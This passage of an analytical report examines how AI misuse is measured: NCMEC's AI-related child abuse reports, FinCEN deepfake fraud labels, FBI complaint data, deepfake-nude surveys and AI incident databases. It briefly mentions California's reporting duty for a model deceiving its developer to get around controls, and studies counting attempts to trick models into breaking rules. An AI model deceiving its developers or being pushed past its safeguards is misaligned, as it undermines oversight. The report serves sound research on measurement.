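NCMEC's technical instructions say the box means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. But an earlier study by Pfefferkorn and a colleague, based on interviews with companies and NCMEC, found that companies ticked it for various reasons. A user might have made a new image, uploaded a known one with a request to alter it, or typed a request and received nothing. The company might also have found an old photograph in its training data. The form has a space for explaining what happened, but a company that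 files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may leave it blank.

NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year project to allow clearer and more detailed reports. It also pointed out that companies decide almost entirely what to include, so the quality of reports would still depend on them even with a better form. Amazon's reports had not included the file, or even its digital fingerprint. NCMEC said it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

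Amazon gives a different account in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026), saying it told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. Both accounts could be true, since warning that a report will lack detail is different from warning that it will probably be wrong. Still, Pfefferkorn asks why neither organisation cleared up the matter when Amazon's reports rose from an average of 84 a day to more than 2,000.

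Companies also failed to mark most of the material the checkbox was meant to record. NCMEC added the option in October 2023. From January 2023 to December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. The companies' total is hard to reconcile with Pfefferkorn's account that Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times in six months, unless the total excludes reports with no file attached.

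It would help to know exactly which reports count toward the AI total. In a June 2026 letter, US Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a report with a "generative AI nexus". He also asked for separate counts of reports from companies, reports from the public, reports based on chatbot conversations, and reports about AI-generated images, including those from nudify services. These counts would be much more useful for measuring misuse than the present total.

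### What is left after removing Amazon's reports

The table shows the other AI-related reports for 2025, as listed on NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
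| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| A connection to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 200,000 |

In March, NCMEC had put the last category at over 133,000. The categories then added up to about 330,000, which was 70,000 short of the roughly 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon. The higher number closes the gap, although NCMEC does not explain the change on its page. NCMEC has also removed the 1.5 million from the page and now gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000".

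These reports still describe serious abuse on a large scale. The second, third and fourth rows add up to 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders depicted in such material in 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders had direct access to the child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds abuse images online, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

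In January, Pfefferkorn made the opposite mistake, concluding that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". An NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes", but that is hard to reconcile with the breakdown NCMEC published two months later.

An analyst counting the reports in which a user misused AI could start with about 185,000, which is the 182,000 plus the 3,000 reports of other uses. Adding all the unclear reports would raise the count to 385,000. The number of offenders is probably much lower, because one user can generate many reports.

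The trend is harder to correct. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If that year's AI total included all of them, the other companies' reports rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000. That is half the published 22-fold increase but still very large. Some of the remaining increase probably reflects better detection or fuller reporting at other AI companies. OpenAI alone filed 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to the *New York Times* figures that Pfefferkorn cites.

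A comparison that starts from 2023 is worse, because the checkbox existed for less than three months of that year. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) still ran a headline in November about a rise of more than 8,400%, based on the increase from 4,700 to 400,000 reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covered the same figures more carefully, noting that the number of reports is not the number of victims and that many reports do not establish what part AI played.

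Recent changes in how companies report could make next year's figures misleading. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon's staff now check each match from the public web before filing a report, so the 2026 total may be far below 1.5 million even if misuse grows. xAI has started including the prompts that users wrote. If NCMEC sorted some reports into the group of 145,000 only because the company had left out the prompt, similar reports will now count as attempts with a prompt, and the number of those attempts could jump even if users' behavior doesn't change.

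### Banks' reports of deepfake fraud

In the 2024 fiscal year, banks and other financial firms filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit (FinCEN, 2025). In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN asked them to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report of suspected fraud using deepfakes (FinCEN, 2024). It said that such reports had been increasing since 2023, but did not give a number.

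Like NCMEC's checkbox, the label groups together different kinds of cases, including a fake driving licence used to open an account, a cloned voice used to beg a grandmother for money, and an executive impersonated on a video call. An account opened with a fake licence may receive money from victims who were deceived without AI, in which case adding up the money in labelled reports would attribute those losses to deepfakes. But FinCEN could sort the cases by reading the written description in each report.

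Banks often detect fake identity documents by re-examining what a customer submitted, searching for the photograph online, or checking the data stored in the image file. They can't run these checks on a phone call that only the victim heard, so labelled reports will tend to overrepresent fake identity documents. Some reports will also be mistaken, because banks have to report a suspicion without waiting for proof.

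FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of labelled reports, although its *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) still directs banks to the alert for filing instructions. Any count would start from zero in November 2024 and rise as more banks learned about the label. FinCEN could measure a trend better by searching for the same words in the written descriptions of reports from before and after that date.

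FinCEN (2026) describes regular trend studies based on banks' reports, and the ABA Banking Journal covers one that examined nearly 34,000 reports of suspected investment scams. The number of reports grew by an average of 10.9% a month. At a steady 10.9% a month, the number would be about 3.5 times as high after a year, but an average of monthly changes can overstate growth. If reports go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8% even though the number ends where it began.

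Money services businesses, a category that includes many cryptocurrency exchanges, reported $5.5 billion in activity related to these scams, and banks and similar institutions reported $6.4 billion. Adding the two figures could count the same money twice if a victim's bank and the exchange that received the transfer both filed reports.

### New duties to report AI incidents

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of incident:

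- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

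The last two are mainly model failures rather than misuse. The thresholds also exclude most ordinary crime. If a fraudster used a chatbot to cheat 1,000 people out of $5,000 each, this law would not require the developer to report the $5 million loss. California could therefore receive no reports in a year when AI fraud was widespread.

California's reporting system avoids the single-checkbox problem because developers have to explain why an incident qualifies and describe it in plain language. But the public will see only anonymised summaries, and the first is not due until 2027. If the state publishes only the total number of incidents, readers won't know how many involved a stolen model and how many involved a model that deceived its developer.

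The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's and might cover some scams and fake nudes, depending on how regulators interpret it.

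A voluntary code of practice asks these companies to describe the chain of events behind an incident and the model's part in it. An analyst would need this information to judge how much of the harm to attribute to AI. However, the EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish or even count the reports. The reports also leave out any incidents the companies don't learn about.

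## Checking against victim complaints and surveys

Victims know about some crimes that AI companies and banks haven't detected, so complaints and surveys offer a separate check on estimates made from payment and usage records. But victims are often wrong about whether an offender used AI, and most victims of fraud never report it to the authorities.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first to count complaints related to AI. The shares and averages below are calculated from its totals.

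| | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | About $21,000 | About $40,000 | – |
| Investment fraud complaints | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was almost twice the overall average, but about two-thirds of the gap arises because AI-related complaints include a larger share of investment fraud. Investment fraud makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and its average loss is about $118,500, compared with about $13,100 for everything else. If AI made no difference to the average loss in either group, AI-related complaints would still average about $33,600.

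The average loss in investment fraud complaints that mention AI is $145,000, 22% more than usual for investment fraud. AI may have helped swindlers take more from each victim. But people who lost more may also have been more likely to mention AI, because they wrote fuller complaints or looked harder for an explanation.

The totals are inexact. The FBI gives each complaint one crime type, but the counts it lists by type for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364. One FBI table lists 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, with $659 million in losses, while another lists 8,712, with $742 million. By either table, at least 74% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, so many of these losses may also be included in the tracing firms' scam totals.

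### What the AI label means

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, even if the victim is wrong about AI being involved. News reports often treated the label as proof that AI was used. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) equates the labelled complaints with AI-enabled scams, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

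Some complaints labelled as AI-related probably involve no AI. Someone who lost their savings on a website that promised profits from an "AI trading bot" would naturally mention AI, even if the bot never existed. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned investors about such offers in 2024. Other victims may say a deepfake fooled them when they were told an ordinary lie, perhaps because being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing. Both errors raise the AI total.

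Victims who don't notice a good fake lower the reported total for AI-related fraud. Of more than $8 billion in reported investment losses, only $632 million had a reported AI link. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but that doesn't follow, because the gap would also appear if the other investment frauds used no AI.

Experiments provide better evidence. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues found that listeners recognised 73% of artificial speech clips. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people who heard a real voice and its clone thought both were the same person about 80% of the time.

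People did even worse with faces and text. In Nightingale and Farid (2022), people distinguished real faces from artificial ones correctly 48% of the time. In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), people judging whether AI had written short personal profiles, including dating profiles, were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy near 50% means people called real faces artificial about as often as they recognised artificial ones. A victim's opinion based on a photograph or written message alone is therefore almost worthless as evidence that AI was used.

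The participants in these experiments knew that some of the examples were fake, and the examples came from weaker AI systems than today's, so people probably notice less during a real scam. But victims can learn more afterwards. A woman who sends money after a call from her "grandson" will find out that he never rang. She will then know that somebody imitated him, but not whether they used software, because swindlers were already using this trick before voice cloning existed.

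We can treat victims as an imperfect detector and apply the same correction as for an AI company's classifier. Of all IC3 complaints, 2.2% mention AI. The table shows what share would actually involve AI under three sets of assumptions.

| Victims who mention AI when the offender used it | Victims who mention AI when the offender did not | Share of complaints that really involve AI |
|---|---|---|
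| 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |

We can therefore learn very little from the 2.2% about how common AI is in online crime. Other evidence points towards the upper rows. All 34 scam insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study used ChatGPT, but only 6% of investment fraud complaints and 2.7% of romance fraud complaints mention AI. The 34 were not a representative sample, but the difference is so large that victims probably don't notice most chatbot use. These figures don't establish whether the chatbots increased the losses.

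People over 60 mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints, less often than other complainants do. Scammers may use less AI against older people, or older victims may be less likely to notice or suspect it. The complaints alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

They can't show a trend yet either, because IC3 did not record the label before 2025.

### Victims who never complain

Most fraud victims don't report the fraud to any authority. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021), a large household survey, found that only about 14% of victims reported it to the police.

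Dividing the reported losses by the share of victims who complain probably overstates the total, because people who lose more have more reason to complain. If 14% of the victims of AI-related crime complained to IC3, and silent victims lost as much on average as those who complained, the $893 million in reported losses would imply a total of $6.4 billion. If complainants instead lost five times as much on average as silent victims, the total would be about $2 billion.

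SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in which AI played some part, because unreported and unrecognised cases are likely to outweigh those mistakenly linked to AI. But $893 million is not a minimum for the harm attributable to AI. If 80% of it really involved AI, and 30% of that would not have happened without AI, only about $214 million of the reported losses would be attributable to AI. Unreported cases could still make the true total higher.

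People also overestimate how readily they would report a crime. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, 53% of young people who had not been victims said they would go to the police if somebody made a fake nude of them. Of the 82 who said it had happened to them, 21% had gone to the police. About a third of those 82 had told a parent or another trusted relative, while 62% of the non-victims thought they would. An analyst who estimated the reporting rate from people's intentions would therefore underestimate the number of unreported cases.

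### Surveys of fake nudes

The dollar losses reported in complaints are a particularly poor measure of sexual abuse. In 2025 people under 20 filed more than 11,000 complaints with IC3 about sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. They reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per complaint. Victims of fake nudes often have no financial loss to report, so researchers have to ask people directly.

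Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024, including 724 aged 13 to 17. It asked them whether, as far as they knew, anyone had ever made a deepfake nude of them. Six percent of those under 18 said yes. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so 6% would be about 1.3 million people.

Late the following year, the organisation asked 657 teenagers the same question for Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), and 4% said yes. The tools had not become harder to find, and the question covers a teenager's whole life, so a real fall seems unlikely. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of two percentage points.

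Both surveys recruited teenagers through their parents or carers, and the 2025 one drew on panels of people who had already agreed to take surveys. Weighting made the samples resemble American teenagers in age, sex, race and region, but it can't correct for other differences between families who join such panels and families who don't.

UNICEF (2026) gives a much larger estimate: at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The estimate comes from a project with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT that surveyed about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country through household interviews. A random sample of households is better for this purpose than an online panel because it also reaches people who would never sign up for surveys.

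UNICEF's statement says the 1.2 million children "disclosed" the abuse, but this number is a projection from the survey samples. UNICEF found a rate of 1 in 25 only "in some countries", where about 40 surveyed children per country said yes. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) applied that rate to children in general and added that one child in every classroom had already been a victim.

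The highest rate comes from Spain. Save the Children's *One in 5 young people in Spain report being victims of AI* (2025) reports that AI-made nude images of one young person in five were shared without their consent before they turned 18. The full study, by Burriel (2025) in *Redes que atrapan* ("Networks that trap"), surveyed 1,008 people aged 18 to 21 online. About 77% were women and 98% were students, and the sample isn't statistically representative, according to a note on methods.

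The excess of women in the sample doesn't explain the high rate, because 18% of the men also said yes, compared with 21% of the women. The answers also conflict, since 20% said that somebody had shared such an image of them but only 16.3% said that somebody had made one. An image has to be made before it can be shared, so at least 37 people, or 3.7% of the sample, seem to have misunderstood one of the questions or answered it carelessly. That share is about the same as the whole rate in Thorn's later survey.

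The timing is also odd. The 20- and 21-year-olds, who made up 45% of the sample, turned 18 between 2021 and 2023, so most of their childhood came before nudify tools were common. If the survey measured AI images accurately, the 18-year-olds should report far more of them than the 21-year-olds. Publishing the results by year of age would make this easy to check.

The best evidence on adults is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), in which Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of such imagery.

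| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | 724 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone made a fake nude of them | Ever | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone made a fake nude of them | Ever | 4% |
| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries | Someone turned their image into a sexual deepfake | Past year | 4% in some countries |
| Burriel | 1,008 people in Spain aged 18–21 | Someone shared an AI-made nude of them | Before age 18 | 20% |
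| Umbach and colleagues | More than 16,000 adults in ten countries | They were victims of fake sexual images | Ever | 2.2% |

### Why the rates differ

The surveys cover different periods. If offenders target a new 1% of teenagers each year from the age of 13, about 5% will have been victims by their 18th birthday. A survey about the past year would find 1%, and a survey of 18-year-olds about their whole childhood would find 5%, although both describe the same amount of abuse. UNICEF's rate of 4% in one year therefore implies much more abuse than Thorn's 4% over a lifetime.

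Age matters for similar reasons. Many of the adults Umbach and colleagues surveyed left school long before anyone could make a fake nude of a classmate in seconds, and older people may be less likely to be targeted.

People can also report only the images they know about, so surveys miss teenagers who don't know that their classmates have a fake nude of them. Fakes are hard to recognise, too. In Thorn's later survey, 7% of teenagers said they had seen a fake nude of another minor, and 13% weren't sure whether they had.

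Finally, a survey's subject can affect who takes part. People who have suffered online abuse may be more willing than others to complete a long questionnaire about it, which would raise the measured rate, or they may avoid it because it is upsetting, which would lower the rate. The Spanish survey was particularly open to this problem because its sample was not random.

### A few wrong answers can double a rate

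Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 are victims, and all of them say so. If 1% of the other 990 answer yes by mistake, the survey counts about 10 extra victims and its estimate doubles from 1% to about 2%. Applied to 21 million American teenagers, that estimate would overstate the number of victims by more than 200,000.

False negatives matter much less than false positives here, as they do with an AI company's detector. If 1% of the 10 victims wrongly answered no, the survey would undercount victims by 0.1 on average.

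Wrong answers may explain a surprising result in Thorn's 2024 survey. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 10% of boys (about 15) but 4% of girls (about five) said that somebody had made a fake nude of them. This is surprising because most nudify services are aimed at pictures of women, and the young people in the survey who admitted making fake nudes had mostly made them of girls or women. The boys may have been telling the truth, since offenders do use fake nudes to extort money from boys. But a handful of joke answers or misread questions would produce the same result, and in the later survey the rate for all teenage boys was 5%.

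Researchers can reduce this error by asking people who say yes to describe briefly what happened, and removing answers that clearly concern something else. They can also include a question about something impossible, such as using an app that doesn't exist. If 1% say they have used it, a 1% rate for a rare crime could come entirely from false answers.

Projecting a small number of answers onto a whole country makes the problem worse. *La trampa de la autoexposición* (Burriel, 2025) is a follow-up to the Spanish study and isn't about AI. In it, 2.5% of the same sample (about 25 people) said that as minors they had received money, gifts or favours for showing sexual images of themselves. The paper concludes that this could be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of children in Spain. Spain has roughly two million people aged 18 to 21, and 2.5% of them is about 50,000. To reach hundreds of thousands,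 we would have to apply the rate to all of Spain's children, including babies.

### One large loss can decide a national total

Surveys that ask how much money people lost have an even bigger problem, because a single answer can greatly change the national estimate. Suppose one person in a sample of 1,000 reports losing $500,000, perhaps by typing two extra zeros. That answer adds $500 to the average loss per person and, across about 260 million American adults, $130 billion to the national total. This is six times all the losses reported to IC3 in 2025.

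Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) found in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that one or two answers often supplied most of a survey's estimate. They calculated that a single claim of $50,000 among 1,000 people is enough to produce an estimate of $10 billion in national losses. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two people's answers would have added $37 billion to the total if the agency had included them.

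These errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but can't report a loss below zero. The "sex" in the title refers to a similar problem. Men report more female partners on average than women report male partners, although the two averages should be equal in a population with as many men as women. Much of the difference comes from a few men who report very large numbers.

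Some large answers are true, so removing all of them would discard real losses. Suppose one adult in 100,000 really loses $500,000 in a year. The true average from these losses is $5 per person, or $1.3 billion nationally. About 99% of surveys of 1,000 people would include none of these victims, giving an estimate of zero. The other 1% would include one, giving an estimate of $130 billion. The average over thousands of surveys would be right, but nearly every individual survey would be badly wrong.

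Real losses are concentrated in this way. In 2025, 12,444 people over 60 told the FBI they had lost more than $100,000. There are roughly 80 million Americans of that age, so a survey of 1,000 of them would include 0.16 such complainants on average. Even if there were five times as many victims as complainants, almost half of such surveys would include no one who had lost that much.

A survey of losses should report how many people lost money, the median loss, and how much of the total comes from the few largest reported losses. If removing one person halves the total, the total isn't a useful national estimate. Researchers can also ask people who report large losses for a bank record or a police report.

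Surveys of fraud give very different estimates of the number of victims. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 1.25% of Americans aged 18 or over were victims of financial fraud in 2017, while an FTC survey of the same year found 15.9% of adults were. The FTC counted a much wider range of deceptive sales, including those of useless weight-loss products. Neither survey included questions about AI.

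People answering survey questions about AI may also be unable to recognize it. *The Artificial Imposter* (2023), a survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries by the security company McAfee, found that 10% said they had personally experienced an AI voice scam. At that rate, about 26 million American adults would have encountered one, more than a thousand times the number of AI-related complaints to IC3 in 2025. The figures aren't comparable, because receiving a suspicious call is much more common than losing money to one. The survey figure is also less reliable because many of those people could not have known whether the voice was artificial, and because McAfee sells protection against scams.

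### When to use a survey instead of payment records

Surveys are better than payment records for counting the people harmed by fake nudes. They include victims of free tools, and they count a victim once even if an offender made 30 images on three sites. Even Thorn's lower rate implies about 840,000 victims among American teenagers, compared with about 275 child victims known to NCMEC. The survey figure covers a longer period and may include many mistaken answers, but it would have to be thousands of times too high to match NCMEC's. Surveys can also show what share of victims complain, which complaint systems can't measure on their own.

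Payment records are better than complaints and surveys for measuring sellers' income and changes from month to month. A survey of 700 teenagers can't reliably detect a rise from 4% to 5%, but a payment company could detect the same proportional rise in sales, 25%, within weeks. For large fraud losses, bank records and traced cryptocurrency payments are more reliable than victims' memories, although they miss some victims. Neither victims nor banks can reliably tell whether the offender used AI.

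Surveys of offenders could help connect payments to harm, but few have tried. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 24 young people (2%) admitted making a fake nude of somebody else. Of these, 71% had found the tools through social media and 53% through search engines. Others may have been unwilling to admit it, and 24 people are too few for precise percentages. To help analysts convert a nudify site's income into a number of victims, researchers could ask more offenders whether they paid, how many images they made and how many people the images showed.

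## Checking against incident databases

Several organisations keep lists of cases in which AI caused harm, drawn mostly from news reports. These reports often describe who did what to whom, which payment records can't show. But the organisations differ on what counts as one case, and journalists cover only a small, unrepresentative share of cases.

### How the three main lists work

Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide whether each one describes a new event. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI. This test is easier to satisfy than the one for attributable harm, because a deepfake scam can qualify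 even if the scammer would have defrauded the same victim in a different way without AI.

Near harm includes a voice-clone scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment. The category usually excludes cases where the system's own safeguards worked, so the AIID leaves out many of the attempts that AI companies block.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses software instead of volunteers to find AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups tagged with AI topics into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated news. The monitor will probably miss a scam if the coverage never mentions AI.

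The third list, AIAAIC, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risks, according to the OECD's catalogue page *AIAAIC Repository*. AIAAIC covers incidents and controversies involving algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The sizes of the first two lists in the table come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the size of AIAAIC comes from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

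| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual or plausible harm involving AI | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| Unit | An event or a connected series of events | A group of articles about one event | An incident or controversy |
| Duplicates | Editors add later articles to the existing entry | Software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones | Curators link reports to the event they describe |
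| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Over 4,500 reports |

The AIAAIC figure counts reports, so it doesn't show that AIAAIC is three times as large as the AIID. One copy of the AIID had 1,405 incidents but 6,787 reports.

Duplicates inflate the OECD's total. Its software collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A single fraud could therefore produce three entries, one each for the crime, the arrest and the trial. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' risk disclosures, used AI models to screen the OECD's records again and group the duplicates before analysing 1,901 incidents.

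Trends in the OECD's data also need care because the monitor switched to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying older records to match.

### What one entry stands for

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 898* covers the theft of access to many companies' cloud-hosted models. The attackers targeted ten services and sold the access through intermediaries. On one day in July 2024, investigators logged more than 61,000 requests in three hours, and a second surge followed two weeks later. Estimates of a victim's potential losses rose from $46,000 to over $100,000 a day.

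The AIID counts all of this as one incident, the same as a single fake video. The entry has two reports, both from the security company Sysdig, and is dated 6 May 2024, the day Sysdig published the first. A monthly chart would therefore show the July attacks in May. The software that sorts AIID entries by type also classified the case as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so it could appear in a count of scams.

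The editors' rules make some of this unavoidable. They allow one entry for a coordinated campaign and discourage a separate entry for every post, image or victim. But the October 2026 edition of the guide also allows separate entries for a campaign and one notable event within it, which counts the same harm twice.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the victims in AIID entries on deepfake investment scams. They found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, a rise of 62%. The 2024 entries described between 13 and 1,101 harms in total, and the 2025 entries between 23 and 970,166. The number of victims could therefore have fallen by 98% or risen about 75,000-fold.

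They also searched both databases for bad chatbot replies about self-harm, which they had separately estimated from OpenAI's data. The results show how much the choice of unit matters.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
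| Harms described in those AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two AIID entries, neither of which describes a single event, account for almost all of the 5,000-fold rise. One is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

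### Two studies of news reports

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024), an early study, examined 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. The researchers found the cases through keyword searches of the news and a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. They removed duplicates, and two researchers read each report to identify the tactics.

Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, with 55 recorded uses, followed by producing or spreading content in bulk (34), running fake online personas (31) and faking evidence (29). Most cases required little technical skill.

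The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%). These are percentages of 249 uses of a tactic, although the paper calls them shares of cases. One case could include several uses. The 249 uses include 37 in research or testing, such as attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. These demonstrate a weakness but are not evidence that anyone was harmed.

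Zhang and colleagues built a much larger collection from news published up to the end of 2025. It covers accidents and failures as well as misuse. Their software identified 264,776 reports of specific events in 683 million news items and grouped them into 54,386 incidents. The category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18% of the incidents, and fraud and manipulation made up 12%.

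The number of incidents depends heavily on the rule for grouping reports. Under a permissive rule, if report A matched B and B matched C, all three joined one group, even if A and C had nothing in common. The joint-payment rule for Bitcoin can spread errors in the same way. The permissive rule grouped more than 260,000 reports as a single incident. The researchers instead required every report in a group to match every other. That rule tends to split incidents, and in a test it produced 476 groups from 351 real incidents. If it split incidents at the same rate across all the data, the 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents.

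The categories are even less reliable. The model that assigned the detailed categories scored 0.58 for agreement with labels that experts had checked, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Other sources give cyberattacks a much smaller share. Cyberattacks were the goal of 1.2% of the tactics that Marchal and colleagues recorded. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) examined 575,000 social media posts about harm from AI and found that 0.5% of them concerned AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks. The categories and periods differ, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot's mistakes, which they see for themselves, than about a cyberattack on a company. We can't tell from any of these shares how common AI-assisted cyberattacks are compared with other misuse.

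### Which cases reach the lists

The language of the sources has a very large effect on the number of reports found. About two-thirds of the event reports in Zhang and colleagues' collection are in Chinese, mainly because the researchers bought a commercial set of negative Chinese news about AI. That set supplied 177,000 event reports, about 50 times as many as the whole AIID. The difference shows how much a mainly English list can miss, but it doesn't mean that China has more AI crime than other countries.

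Even in English, the collection's main news archive supplied 80,200 event reports, compared with about 6,100 from the AIID and AIAAIC together. Much of the AIID's coverage depends on what a few volunteers read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions to the database.

Heavily covered cases are much more likely to reach the AIID under this system. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 30% of the groups had only one report, while the largest had 151. If volunteers had a 1% chance of noticing each report, a case with one report would have a 1% chance of reaching the AIID, while a case with 151 would have a 78% chance.

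Famous victims attract news coverage. Nearly all the cases Marchal and colleagues found of people selling AI-made sexual images involved celebrities. Surveys find the same abuse among ordinary teenagers, few of whom appear in the news.

Coverage may also decline once a crime is familiar. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, found that some of its 14 themes were losing share of coverage while others gained. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that AIID cases of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. There may have been less misinformation, or journalists may have stopped treating it as news. The AIID's rules also give more weight to novel cases, because editors can list a new case as a "variant" of an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are similar. Comparing the number of news stories with repeated surveys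 of the same crime would help distinguish a loss of media interest from a real decline in the crime.

Crimes that nobody recognises as involving AI don't reach incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues found only two AIID entries on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms in the year to October 2025. The telecoms company Verizon recorded 50 data breaches at such firms in the same period. No source shows how many of the 50 involved AI, but Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use it.

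The best direct test of the AIID concerns accidents rather than misuse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID's entries on self-driving cars with the collisions that companies must report to California. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22. The monthly counts were almost uncorrelated (0.12), and allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.20.

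The mismatch is partly because the two sources cover different things. The AIID includes cars outside California and Teslas under human supervision, and many of the collisions reported to the regulator were presumably too minor to make the news. Criminals don't report their crimes to a regulator, however, and the AIID is unlikely to cover crimes that people try to hide any better than it covers collisions.

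I know of no published figure for how much the three lists overlap.

 

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring the overlap between databases when they merged the AIID and AIAAIC. The combined list had 1,752 incidents with enough detail to use, but they did not report how many appeared in both. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw largely on the same news. If so, a case that appears in both is not much better established than a case that appears in only one.

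### Why the count rises

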